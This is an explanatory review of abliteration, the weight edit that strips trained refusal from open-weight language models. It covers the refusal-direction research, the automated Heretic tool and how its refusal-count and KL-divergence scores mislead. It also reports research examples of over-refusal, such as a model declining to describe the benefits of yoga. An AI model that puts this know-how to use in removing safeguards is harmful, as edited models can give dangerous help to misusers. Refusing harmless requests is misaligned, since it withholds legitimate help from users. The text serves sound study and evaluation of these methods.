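# Automated tools that remove refusals from open-weight language models: what they optimise and how their results are audited

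## How refusal removal works and how it was automated

Abliteration edits a language model's weights, without retraining, so that the model refuses fewer requests. The technique dates from 2024 and works only on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. People first made these edits by hand, trying a few variants and reading the replies. Public tools now automate the process by generating many candidate edits, scoring each on how often the edited model still refuses and how much its other behaviour has changed, and using the scores to search for better candidates. The best documented of these tools is Heretic, by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann. Its reported results rest on those two scores, which are rough proxies for whether the model now answers and whether the edit has damaged it.

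### Open weights and trained refusal

A language model consists of a large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively short program that uses them to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them, as Google does with Gemma, Alibaba with Qwen and Meta with Llama. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own hardware and change the weights, and the publisher cannot recall their copy.

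A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request. Late in training, developers take a model that can already continue text and train it further on example answers and on judgements of which answers are better, until it helps with ordinary requests and declines harmful ones. The model's weights store this behaviour, along with everything else the model has learned. A company that hosts its own model can also add filters and suspend accounts, but when someone downloads a model, its trained refusal is often the only safeguard included. The new owner can remove that safeguard by editing the weights.

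### The refusal direction

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for every token. These lists are the model's internal activations. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the entries. Researchers had already linked particular directions to a text's sentiment, language or topic.

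In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran each model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, averaged the activations within each set, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is the refusal direction. It varies by layer and token position, so they tested the candidates and kept the most effective one for each model.

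They then intervened on the refusal direction in 13 chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. When the researchers erased the component of the activations along this direction, refusal rates fell and the models gave unsafe answers. When they added the direction, models began to refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. These results show that the direction was necessary for refusal and sufficient to produce it.

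Erasing the refusal direction from a model's activations as it runs does not change the downloaded file. To make the change permanent, Arditi and colleagues edited the weights that write to those activations so that they could no longer add anything along that direction. The two interventions are mathematically equivalent. Unlike earlier fine-tuning attacks, the permanent one needs no further training and no examples of harmful answers.

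The edit's measured success depended on the test. On 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set for attacks on refusal, a classifier counted 84% of the edited Qwen 14B's answers as successful attacks, compared with 9.5% for direct requests to the original model. The edited Llama-2 7B scored 23% when the test included the model's default system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) and 80% when it did not.

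Later work disputes the idea that a single direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) searched for regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They found such regions, which they call concept cones, with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, so refusal in these models has no unique direction.

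People also use "refusal" for several different things. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven sets of prompts. Some sets called for refusal on safety grounds, others because the request was too vague or beyond the model's abilities, and one consisted of harmless requests that models wrongly decline. In Gemma-2-9B the directions were distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet strengthening any of them had much the same effect: the model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones in about the same proportion. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model refused. Suppressing a direction had less uniform effects. With the safety direction removed, safety refusals collapsed, but the models still declined roughly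 30 to 50% of the requests that were vague, unsupported or addressed to the model as if it were human.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, estimated how many directions are needed to control refusal. They define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that can reliably induce and suppress it, with little gain from adding more. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough, in agreement with Arditi and colleagues, and any of several distinct directions worked about equally well. For refusals in general contexts, such as a model following an instruction to decline every request, even five directions were not enough.

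The internal geometry of refusal is therefore more complex than the 2024 title suggests. But Young (2026), reviewing the dispute in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, points out that a representation with many dimensions does not prove that removal must use many directions. For safety refusals, which these tools target, the evidence from Wang and colleagues still favours the simpler view that one direction is enough. They tested only two models, both from 2024, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to larger or more recent ones.

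### From hand-picked edits to automatic search

Early refusal removal relied on human judgement. In June 2024 Maxime Labonne published a tutorial on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* (2024), that brought the method to hobbyists. Labonne's procedure produced replies to four test requests under each of 20 candidate directions and discarded replies containing either of two stock refusal phrases. A person then read the rest and chose a direction. The chosen edit stopped the refusals but lowered the model's scores on every benchmark Labonne ran. A further round of training recovered most of the loss, though not on a set of school mathematics problems.

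Four requests are too few to base a choice on, and someone checking whether a model has stopped refusing may not notice that it has become worse at arithmetic. People also differed in where in the model they intervened and how strongly. Young notes that models retain much more of their capability with some tools than with others.

Weidmann turned the choice into a numerical search. In the tool's documentation, *Heretic* (2025), published under his account name p-e-w, he describes the aim as minimising both the number of refusals and the divergence from the original model. In each trial, the tool proposes an edit and applies it to the original weights. It then gives the edited model a set of harmful prompts and counts the replies that contain a phrase from a list of refusal phrases. It also runs a set of harmless prompts and computes the KL divergence, a measure of how far the edited model's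 probabilities for the first token of its reply have moved from the original's. Both numbers go to an optimiser, a general-purpose program that uses the record of earlier trials to propose the next edit. At the end, one of the many scored trials becomes the released model.

No one has to read a reply or understand the model's internals at any point in this loop. Weidmann writes that anyone who can run a command-line program can use the tool, and that it takes about 45 minutes on a consumer graphics card for a model with 8 billion parameters.

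Weidmann's main comparison uses Gemma 3 12B, which originally refused 97 of 100 harmful test prompts. Heretic's version refused 3, as did each of two versions that other people had abliterated. Divergence was 0.16 for Heretic's version and 1.04 and 0.45 for the other two, from which Weidmann infers that Heretic did less damage to the model's capabilities. The numbers come from Heretic's own evaluation function, and only Heretic's version was produced by searching for low values on these two measures, so its good results are unsurprising. Weidmann cautions that such metrics are no substitute for human evaluation, and quotes favourable comments from users beside the table.

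Heretic began with direction-based methods, which edit a model to suppress one or a few refusal directions. The directions come from comparing harmful and harmless prompts, and the search determines only how to suppress them. Most later variants keep this scheme. Some change how the direction is removed, to limit side effects, and others remove several directions at once.

Optimisation-based methods skip the estimate. The main example is Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), which Young says is now the default in Heretic 2.0. For each part of the model that it targets, ARA fits a change to the weights with the objective of moving outputs for harmful prompts towards those for harmless prompts, while keeping outputs for harmless prompts the same. The method does not assume that refusal lies along a line, so it can in principle also counter other mechanisms that produce refusals, provided their effects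 pass through the targeted parts. However, it is less closely tied to any theory of what the edit removes, and Young warns that the fit may follow peculiarities of the prompts it used.

ARA's developer presented it as a response to newer models, on which ordinary directional ablation "tends to be woefully inadequate". The developer made that claim in a proposal to change Heretic's code, without a published evaluation, and Young's study is, to Young's knowledge, the first independent test of it. The two families differ in several ways, including how much they allow the weights to change and what the search can vary. Young points out that if one family does better on some model, that would be evidence about kinds of edit and would not settle which picture of refusal is right.

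### Use, and the arguments over it

The Heretic repository dates from 21 September 2025, according to ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. Three months after the first release, Weidmann announced version 1.2 on Reddit as -p-e-w- and said the community had made and published more than 1,300 models with the tool. He estimated that these were over a third of all abliterated models ever published, and the vast majority of those published since Heretic came out. A March 2026 copy of the documentation gives the number of community models as "well over 1,000", and the copy that ecosyste.ms held in mid-2026 gives it as well over 3,000.

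All of these figures come from the project. The 1,300 includes quantised copies, which are compressed versions of already edited models, so the number of distinct edits is smaller. The later figure links to a Hugging Face listing of models tagged "heretic", which depends on how uploaders label their work. None of the counts measures how many people run the models. They do support the weaker claim that within a year of its release Heretic had become a common way of making such models, perhaps the most common.

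Development has stopped, and the repository has been archived as read-only on GitHub since 28 November 2026. Other developers continue the work in a community fork (a separate copy of the code), Vinay-Umrethe's *heretic*. Its description lists reducing sycophancy and formulaic prose as well as removing refusals.

People who make these models often object to refusal itself. Weidmann calls it censorship and puts "safety alignment" in quotation marks, and the project's home page, *Take control of the most important technology of our time*, offers models that always follow the user's instructions. A narrower complaint is over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Joad and colleagues treat over-refusal as a separate category of refusal that has no legitimate basis. This complaint is easier to accept than the broad one, but the edits do not separate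 wrongful refusals from warranted ones well. When Joad and colleagues suppressed the safety direction, wrongful refusals fell almost to zero, but warranted safety refusals collapsed too.

Security testing is a more practical motive, since a tester who needs a model to write or analyse attack code gains little from one that declines. heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026) covers a start-up that earns money from models whose refusals it has removed, and notes both the help to security teams and the new risks of misuse. Arditi and colleagues instead wanted to understand how refusal works inside a model. They presented their edit as evidence of how brittle safety training is, and hoped it would inform decisions about releasing open models responsibly. *Heretic and the new reality of modifiable AI safety* (2026) makes a similar point to security leaders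 and governance teams.

People who consider refusal removal dangerous base their concern on the same facts. The edit takes little compute, it needs no expertise once a tool automates it, and nobody can withdraw the edited model after publication. Even Labonne, who complained that the Llama 3 models were heavily censored, called refusal crucial for preventing misuse.

The harm from removing refusals depends on what the edited model can do. Young cites an experiment in which projecting out a single direction raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another, edited coding models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into software, but their size limited how well they succeeded. These results suggest that removing refusals is somewhat less dangerous, and somewhat less useful to security testers, than it might seem. They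 are less reassuring about future models, because the limit is the underlying model's ability. Arditi and colleagues judged in 2024 that a successful attack on the chat assistants of the day had modest consequences, but they expected the stakes to rise as models gained the autonomy to act in the world.

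## The refusal count: what the first objective measures

The refusal count is the first of the two scores that Heretic's search tries to lower. According to Young, Heretic 2.0 gives an edited model 100 harmful requests, called the development prompts, and limits each reply to 100 tokens, or roughly 75 English words. A reply counts as a refusal if it is empty or contains any of 33 marker phrases anywhere in its text.

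The model writes each reply greedily, taking the most probable token at every step. Most people who chat with a model get randomly sampled replies, so a model that declines once may answer on a second attempt. One greedy reply per prompt cannot show how often this happens.

Marker phrases either express a refusal or describe the subject of a request. The examples in Young (2025), *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, include "sorry", "I cannot" and "as an AI", but also "illegal" and "unethical". A model that writes "I cannot" is usually declining, but it can use the word "illegal" while answering in full.

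Phrase matching takes almost no computing time, always gives the same result for the same replies, and lets anyone see why a particular reply counted as a refusal. Speed matters because a search of 100 trials, the number in Young's 2026 study, has to score 10,000 replies. But the method detects wording, while readers of the count usually want to know whether the model helped.

### Four kinds of reply

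*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a test of how models respond to unsafe requests, counts a reply as fulfilment if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the request, even if it opens with a warning or an apology. It counts every other reply as a refusal, including a cheerful one with nothing useful in it.

A harmless example shows how much this definition differs from a phrase list. Suppose a developer trained a model to refuse questions about boiling eggs, and someone then edited the model and asked it how to hard-boil an egg.

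| What the model does | Invented reply | Refusal count | Rule of Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | "I cannot help with boiling eggs." | Refusal | Refusal |
| Answers with a disclaimer | "Selling undercooked eggs may be illegal. Boil yours for ten minutes, then cool it in cold water." | Refusal | Fulfilment |
| Complies uselessly | "Certainly! The secret of a good boiled egg is to boil it for the right length of time." | Not a refusal | Refusal |
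| Complies usefully | "Boil it for ten minutes, then cool it in cold water." | Not a refusal | Fulfilment |

The two methods disagree on the disclaimer and on the useless reply. These errors push the count in opposite directions, so the total can look right even when many of the labels are wrong. Other errors are easy to construct. "Eggs are best left to professional cooks" is a refusal with no marker phrase, and a requested letter of apology will probably contain the marker "sorry".

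Neither method checks whether the answer is correct. If the model had recommended boiling the egg for forty seconds, the phrase list would have detected no refusal, and a human labeller who didn't know how long eggs take to cook might well have marked the request as fulfilled.

### Sampling error in a count out of 100

Even a phrase list that made no mistakes would leave some uncertainty, because 100 prompts pin down a refusal rate only loosely. A common way to express this is the Wilson interval, a range of true rates that are statistically compatible with the observed count. For x refusals among n prompts, with p = x/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

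[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Three refusals in 100 give p = 0.03. The interval has a midpoint of 0.047 and a half-width of 0.037, so the true rate could plausibly lie between about 1.0% and 8.5%. With no refusals, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²), or about 3.7%, so a model with a perfect score may still refuse as many as one request in 27.

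Small differences between edited models therefore mean little. In Weidmann's comparison of three edited versions of Gemma 3 12B, each refused 3 of 100 prompts, and each count has the same wide interval. A fourth version that refused none would have differed from each of the others on only three prompts, all in its favour. Three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four, so chance could easily explain the difference.

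The interval also assumes that the prompts are a random sample and that nobody used them to choose the model. The refusal count meets neither assumption, and it violates the second because Heretic's search selects for low counts on these same prompts. As Young noted in 2025, the interval leaves out any errors caused by the phrase list.

### Where phrase lists and classifiers disagree

Researchers and users have compared phrase lists with trained classifiers, including judges (separate language models that label replies). The phrase list counted far too many refusals in one comparison, far too few in another, and about the right number on average in a third.

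The first of these is a check that Young ran for the 2025 study on 900 existing replies from six edited models. It compared the phrase list's labels with those of a small classifier trained to tell refusals from answers with disclaimers. The phrase list labelled 72.2% of the replies as non-refusals. The classifier's figure, which counts disclaimers as answers, was 95.7%. The published percentages imply that the list flagged about 250 replies as refusals and that the classifier labelled 28 of those as refusals too.

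The choice of scoring method also changed which models looked most compliant. The edited Qwen2.5-7B had the lowest non-refusal rate of the six under the phrase list, at 50.0%, but the classifier counted no refusals from it. The edited Llama-3.1-8B ranked first for compliance under the phrase list and fifth under the classifier.

Young attributes most of the disagreement to answers that keep some safety language, but this cannot fully explain the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The list flagged 75 of its 150 replies, while the classifier labelled 34 as disclaimers and none as refusals. The classifier therefore labelled at least 41 of the flagged replies as ordinary answers. A likely cause is the list's inclusion of words such as "illegal", which describe the topic.

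When Young dropped these generic safety words from the list, the share of non-refusals rose to 96.8%, close to the classifier's 95.7%. But the two methods still largely disagreed about which replies were refusals. The shorter list flagged about 29 replies and the classifier about 39, with only 11 flagged by both.

The evidence for undercounting comes from Heretic's users. Young cites a public comparison in pull request 196, a proposed change to Heretic's code, where phrase matching found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 prompts and a language-model judge found more than 33. A second report, also cited by Young, gave recall, the share of actual refusals caught, as about 0.48 for the phrase list and 0.77 for a judge. Nobody has reviewed either report, so they are best read as signs that large undercounts can happen.

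These results suggest that phrase matching does not have fixed error rates that a reader could correct for. In the 2025 check, the phrase list flagged about 26% of the replies that the classifier did not label as refusals. At that rate, a model that never refused would score about 26 out of 100, yet Heretic users report scores of 3.

The largest comparison is in Young's 2026 study, which gave 42 edited models 972 harmful prompts that had been used in neither the search nor the selection. The study labelled the replies with WildGuard, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that identifies refusals and harmful replies. Matching phrases in the first 100 tokens, as Heretic does, gave a refusal rate that was on average 0.5 percentage points higher than WildGuard's, with a 95% interval from −1.0 to +1.9. Young had predicted that phrase matching would undercount refusals, because a search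 that penalises certain phrases should favour models that avoid those phrases without complying.

The two methods agreed less closely on individual models than on the average across models. They differed by an average of 7.0 points per model, and the difference was statistically significant for 25 of the 42 models. The phrase list was higher for 14 of those and lower for 11. People who use the count are usually interested in one particular model, so the average agreement is little help to them.

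### Window length and late disclaimers

Much of the disagreement between the phrase list and WildGuard depends on how many tokens from the start of a reply are checked against the list. Young let the models write up to 512 tokens, then compared the methods while varying that number. The table gives the phrase list's refusal rate minus WildGuard's, in percentage points. WildGuard classified the whole reply in every row except the 256-token row, where it was also limited to the first 256 tokens.

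| Text searched for phrases | All replies | Replies that ended on their own | Replies cut off at 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 tokens | +0.5 | −10.4 | +11.0 |
| First 256 tokens | +3.8 | −5.6 | +13.0 |
| Whole reply | +8.4 | −1.2 | +17.7 |

A longer window contains more of the listed phrases, so the phrase list's refusal rate rises down each column. WildGuard's refusal rate hardly changed with the amount of text, at 32.1% for the first 256 tokens and 31.5% for the full replies.

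The replies that reached the limit were mostly long answers, and WildGuard labelled about 11% of them as refusals. A long answer has room for a warning or a closing disclaimer, which the phrase list counts as a refusal and WildGuard usually does not. Among the replies that ended on their own, WildGuard labelled 52% as refusals. In this group, the 100-token window missed many replies whose first marker phrase came later, and searching the whole text removed most of the difference between the phrase list's count and WildGuard's.

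The average at 100 tokens is nearly perfect because two errors of about ten points each cancelled out, which happened because the 42 models produced almost equal numbers of finished and cut-off replies. The count will tend to be too high for a model that mostly writes long answers and too low for one that mostly writes short replies. Young also tested eight edited models that other people had released. The phrase list flagged 17.3% of their replies as refusals based on the first 100 tokens, while WildGuard flagged 6.4% based on the full replies.

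### Why agreement fell after editing

Totals can match by accident, so Young also measured agreement reply by reply, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If two methods agree on a share A of the replies, and would agree on a share C if each assigned labels at random at its usual rates, then kappa is (A − C)/(1 − C). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

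When phrases were counted over the whole reply, kappa between the phrase list and WildGuard was 0.73 for the original models and 0.39 for the edited ones. The two methods disagreed on about 8% of the original models' replies and about 28% of the edited models' replies. For the edited models, observed agreement was 0.717 and agreement expected by chance was 0.537, which gives the kappa of 0.39.

The original models refused about 80% of the harmful prompts, and either method easily recognises a plain refusal in stock words. Editing the models removes many of these refusals, so a larger share of the remaining replies is ambiguous, such as answers with warnings attached. Young cites a comparison by Cui and colleagues that fits this explanation, in which phrase matching differed from a GPT-4 judge by only 0.2 to 5.5 points on six unmodified models.

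Kappa can also fall because one label becomes rare. That does not explain the drop here, since refusals went from about four fifths of the replies to about a third, which is a more even split. A rare label probably contributes to the even lower kappa of 0.18 for the eight models released by others, where WildGuard found few refusals of any kind.

### How reliable the judges are

None of these comparisons shows that the judge was right, because that requires human labels. Xie and colleagues collected 7,040 of them, for which six of the authors labelled replies from unedited models. On the 4,400 labels reserved for testing, phrase matching had a kappa of 0.37 with the human labels, the HarmBench classifier 0.53, WildGuard 0.61 and GPT-4o 0.79. Five chat models that the team fine-tuned on the remaining labels scored between 0.81 and 0.84, though they had the advantage of learning from the same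 labellers and the same set of requests.

On this evidence, WildGuard is clearly more accurate than a phrase list but less accurate than the best judges. Its advantage over phrase matching may be smaller on plain English requests. Half of the labelled replies were to altered requests, including translated and encoded ones, and models sometimes responded to these with nonsense. The human labellers counted nonsense as refusal, but phrase matching misses it because it contains no stock refusal phrase.

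A judge's own safety training can also interfere with its labelling. When Xie and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B to reason step by step before labelling a reply, its kappa was −0.51, because it often reacted to the unsafe request and declined to give a judgement.

Young acknowledges that nobody has yet checked WildGuard against human labels on the replies of edited models. Two studies that Young cites give reason to expect errors. When Eiras and colleagues rewrote harmful replies as stories, the share that WildGuard missed rose from 2% to 12%, and the share that the HarmBench classifier missed rose from 12% to 36%. Rocchetti and Ferrara checked some labels by hand and found that a language-model judge counted too many refusals among answers surrounded by disclaimers. Such answers are common after editing.

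Young's second judge, Qwen3Guard, agreed well with WildGuard, with a kappa of 0.90 on the original models and 0.82 on the edited ones, so the results are less likely to depend on a quirk of one judge. But this agreement doesn't reveal any mistakes that both judges make.

The OLMo models in the study pose a further complication. They come from the same developer as WildGuard, and their training data include about 50,000 prompts from the dataset used to train that judge.

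When the phrase list and WildGuard disagree about an edited model's reply, no one can yet say in general which is correct. Young estimates that labelling 100 disputed replies by hand for each pair of models would be enough to measure an error rate near 10% to within about 6 percentage points. Young also recommends labelling 50 replies on which the methods agree, to look for errors they share.

### From few refusals to harmful help

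A low refusal count supports only some of the premises needed to conclude that the model now gives harmful help.

One premise is that the model refuses few requests of the tested kind. A low count is some evidence for this, subject to the sampling and labelling errors above. Inferring from a high count that the model refuses many requests is no safer. A developer who saw half of the edited Qwen2.5-7B's replies flagged might think that much of its refusal training had survived, although the classifier found no refusals.

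The test requests must also resemble those that people would make. Heretic's development prompts derive from AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions from 2023. Xie and colleagues point out that every request in AdvBench is phrased as a command. When they reworded their own requests as questions, the share that the unedited Mistral 7B fulfilled fell from 67% to 54%. They also found that earlier test sets covered some subjects, such as fraud, much more heavily than others, such as self-harm. A refusal count from one set may therefore be a poor predictor of refusals for other subjects or styles of request.

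The argument also assumes that any reply that isn't a refusal is an attempt to give the harmful help. In Young's 2026 study, gibberish made up no more than 0.6% of the replies from any original or main edited model. But of the larger edited models' replies that WildGuard did not label as refusals, the HarmBench classifier classified 75.1% as harmful and WildGuard 55.8%. Roughly a quarter of these replies, and perhaps more than two fifths, were therefore not harmful compliance. Some might have become harmful if they had continued, since about two thirds of all non-refusals reached the 512-token limit.

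The last premise is that the model's help works. This is the hardest to test, because judging a dangerous answer takes expertise and can itself be dangerous. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this difficulty by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. For example, they instructed or trained models to decline mathematics or biology questions, used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal) to obtain answers, and checked those answers against the known ones.

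The jailbreak tax is the proportion of its original accuracy that a model loses on the questions it answers after a jailbreak. If a model originally solved 90% of the problems and a jailbreak reduces its accuracy on the problems it answers to 45%, the tax is 50%. In the experiments, the tax reached 92% for some jailbreaks and was close to zero for others, even when they were equally effective at getting past refusals.

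These figures do not apply to abliteration, because many jailbreaks reword the question or add text around it, while abliteration edits the weights and leaves the question unchanged. The experiments do show that a model can be willing to answer without answering correctly. However, some methods restored the answers with almost no loss of accuracy, so a newly compliant model is not necessarily incompetent.

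Compliance is easily confused with code quality when an edited coding model is compared with the original. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) removed refusals from models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and refusal fell to zero or nearly zero in all of them. The edited 14-billion-parameter model produced syntactically valid code for at least 95% of the requests, against 0% for the original. The original had refused every request, so there was no code to check, and the researchers say the comparison measures compliance, not code quality.

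*Ablating Safety* (David and Gervais, 2026) tests for this distinction by scoring success on security tasks, general ability and responses to out-of-scope requests separately. It also runs some of the outputs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or malicious code can do no damage. These tests showed unsafe compliance rising much faster than success on security tasks, as described earlier. A refusal count would have shown only the rise in compliance. It would also miss false answers from models with a defence designed to supply them once refusal is gone.

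Even a correct answer may add little if the user could have found it elsewhere. Nikolić and colleagues note that evaluations of jailbreaks often don't establish whether an internet search would have worked as well. Finding out requires comparing people who have the edited model with people who don't. No score computed from the model's replies can replace that comparison.

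## The divergence measure: what the second objective protects

An edit that made a model produce only gibberish would do very well on the refusal count, because gibberish contains no refusal phrases. Heretic's second objective, a low KL divergence from the original model on harmless prompts, guards against such damage. However, tests of edited models only weakly support the inference that a low divergence means preserved abilities, and ability tests also fail to detect some side effects.

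### KL divergence

Before it writes each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the original model gives token i the probability P(i), and the edited model gives it Q(i), the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) ln[P(i)/Q(i)]

where the sum runs over all the tokens. The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. Identical probabilities give a divergence of zero, and there is no upper limit.

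Suppose that only two tokens are possible. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the edited model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is then

0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037 nats

The formula weights each token by its probability under the original model, so swapping the two models changes the result to 0.044. The divergence also doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. If the original model always begins a reply with one particular token, and the edited model begins with a different one one time in twenty, the divergence is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, whether the new token is a synonym or nonsense.

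Heretic calculates this number for the first token of the reply to each of 100 harmless prompts and takes the average. The calculation takes little compute because the model processes each prompt only once and does not have to write a reply.

### Beyond the first token

The first token of a reply often reveals little about whether the answer is correct. Suppose someone asks how many minutes there are in two and a half hours. The original model replies, "There are 150 minutes," and the edited model replies, "There are 130 minutes." If both models assign the same probability to every possible first token, the first-token KL divergence is zero, even though the edited model gets the answer wrong.

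Conversely, an edited model can change its first token without losing anything, as when it replies, "Two and a half hours is 150 minutes."

Full-sequence divergence extends the comparison to every token of a reply. In the version that Young used in 2026, the original model first writes a reply of N tokens, y₁ to y_N. The edited model then processes the same text and, at each position, gives a probability for the token that the original chose. The divergence is the average difference in log probability:

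(1/N) Σ [ln p_original(yₜ) − ln p_edited(yₜ)]

Each probability depends on the prompt and on the original's earlier tokens, so the edited model does not generate its own reply. In the example, we treat each of the ten words as one token and assume that the models differ only at the number. If the original gives "150" a probability of 0.98 and the edited model gives it 0.20, the difference there is ln(0.98/0.20), or 1.59. The average over the ten tokens is 0.16 nats per token.

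This measure uses only the tokens that the original model chose and ignores the alternatives, so it is not strictly a KL divergence. Of the 350 harmless prompts that Young used, 250 came from XSTest, a test set for exaggerated refusals. Wrongful refusals on the 350 prompts fell significantly in 41 of the 42 main edited models. Some of the measured divergence therefore probably reflects models that had started to answer harmless questions, a change that many users would welcome.

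### The Gemma 3 12B comparison

The table below shows Weidmann's comparison of three edited versions of Gemma 3 12B. The last column, added here, puts the divergences on a more familiar scale. It shows the probability an edited model would give the original's first token if the original had been certain of that token.

| Version of Gemma 3 12B | Refusals out of 100 | First-token KL divergence | Probability left on the original's token |
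|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97 | 0 | 100% |
| Labonne's edit | 3 | 1.04 | 35% |
| huihui-ai's edit | 3 | 0.45 | 64% |
| Heretic's edit | 3 | 0.16 | 85% |

One strength of the comparison as evidence for Weidmann's claim that Heretic did less damage is that the three edits start from the same model and have the same refusal count. Differences in divergence therefore cannot come from the choice of model, and they are unlikely to come from large differences in how much refusal each edit removed.

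But the table contains no test of capabilities. The conclusion therefore assumes that a change in the first token is a good guide to changes in the rest of the reply, and that changes in the reply are a good guide to lost ability. The invented replies above show that the first assumption can fail. Finding out how often it fails in practice requires ability scores for edited models whose divergence is also known.

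### Four tools and sixteen models

In 2025 Young compared four abliteration tools on sixteen chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The tools were Heretic, DECCP, ErisForge and an abliterator by the developer FailSpy. Heretic searched over 50 trials for each model. DECCP and ErisForge are single-pass tools, which calculate one edit without searching for a better one. Young used each tool's recommended settings and reported a single run for each result.

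Not every tool worked on every model, and benchmark tests are expensive, so the measurements cover much less than four tools times sixteen models.

| Number of models with | Heretic | DECCP | ErisForge | FailSpy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A successful edit | 16 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| A published divergence and refusal count | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ability scores before and after the edit | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

A further model, Zephyr-7B-beta, had ability scores only after editing, so they cannot show a loss.

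The ability tests were MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects; HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene; and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. GSM8K scores changed most. The next table gives each model's change in percentage points, along with the first-token KL divergence of Heretic's edit.

| Model | Divergence, Heretic | GSM8K, Heretic | GSM8K, DECCP | GSM8K, ErisForge |
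|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.043 | −4.47 | −0.99 | −0.23 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.248 | −18.81 | +1.51 | −0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.317 | −0.15 | −0.91 | −0.23 |
| Average | | −7.81 | −0.13 | −0.28 |

Heretic's edit of Yi-1.5-9B reduced the model's score from 70.89% to 52.08%, a loss of more than a quarter of its correct answers. The edit of Mistral-7B had a higher divergence than the Yi edit but barely lowered the model's score. DeepSeek-7B had the lowest divergence of the eight models for which Young reported it, far below the 0.1 that the paper associates with "excellent preservation", but its score fell by more than four points.

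Each GSM8K score has a 95% interval of about ±2.4 to 2.7 points. The fall for Yi-1.5-9B is much too large to be due to the choice of test questions, and the fall for DeepSeek-7B is probably real. The other changes in the table are small enough to be due to chance. On MMLU and HellaSwag, no tool's average loss reached one point.

Young suggests that the parts of a model that handle refusal may overlap with those that handle mathematics. A simpler explanation, which the paper also mentions, is that a mathematics problem takes several steps and one mistake can spoil the answer. In a ten-step solution, an extra 3% risk of error at each step would lower a score of 71% to about 52%. An edit could easily add that much risk without affecting how the reply begins.

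The results clearly show that a low divergence does not guarantee that a model keeps its abilities, but they are much weaker evidence for ranking the tools. Heretic's average loss of 7.81 points comes mostly from Yi-1.5-9B, and without that model it would be 2.31. Heretic's search also involves random choices, so another run on Yi-1.5-9B might have done less damage.

More importantly, the paper gives no refusal counts for DECCP and ErisForge on these models, so readers cannot tell whether the single-pass tools did less damage while removing as many refusals, or just removed fewer. An edit that hardly changed a model would preserve its mathematical ability but also leave its refusals in place.

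The comparison also contains no evidence about high divergences, where the measure might be most useful for detecting damage. Heretic's edits of Qwen2.5-7B and StableLM-2-12B had by far the highest divergences of the eight, at 1.646 and 1.605, but Young reported no benchmark scores for either.

### Ability and divergence in the 2026 study

Young's 2026 study measured both kinds of divergence and compared edited models with their originals on five benchmarks: GSM8K, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), IFEval (a test of following explicit instructions), and HumanEval and MBPP (two sets of short programming tasks). Only edits with a first-token KL divergence of at most 0.1 qualified for selection.

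If divergence tracks damage, the models that diverged most from their originals should have lost the most ability. Young tested this across 56 edited models with Spearman's rho, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. Rho would be close to −1 if ability fell consistently as divergence rose.

| Measure of divergence | Correlation with capability change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
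| First-token | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.24 |
| Full-sequence | −0.48 | −0.66 to −0.24 |

First-token KL divergence therefore gave no useful indication of which models had lost ability, while full-sequence divergence gave a moderate one.

The first result covers only a narrow range of first-token divergences, because the cap had already excluded edits with large ones, and a correlation is hard to detect when one of the quantities barely varies. The result shows that a model at 0.02 is not reliably better preserved than one at 0.09, but a model at 1.0 could still be less well preserved than either. The comparison also mixes models with different vocabularies, and Young notes that first-token divergences may not be comparable between them.

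Noise in the benchmarks is a less convincing excuse. It would weaken both correlations, but full-sequence divergence still predicted some of the losses.

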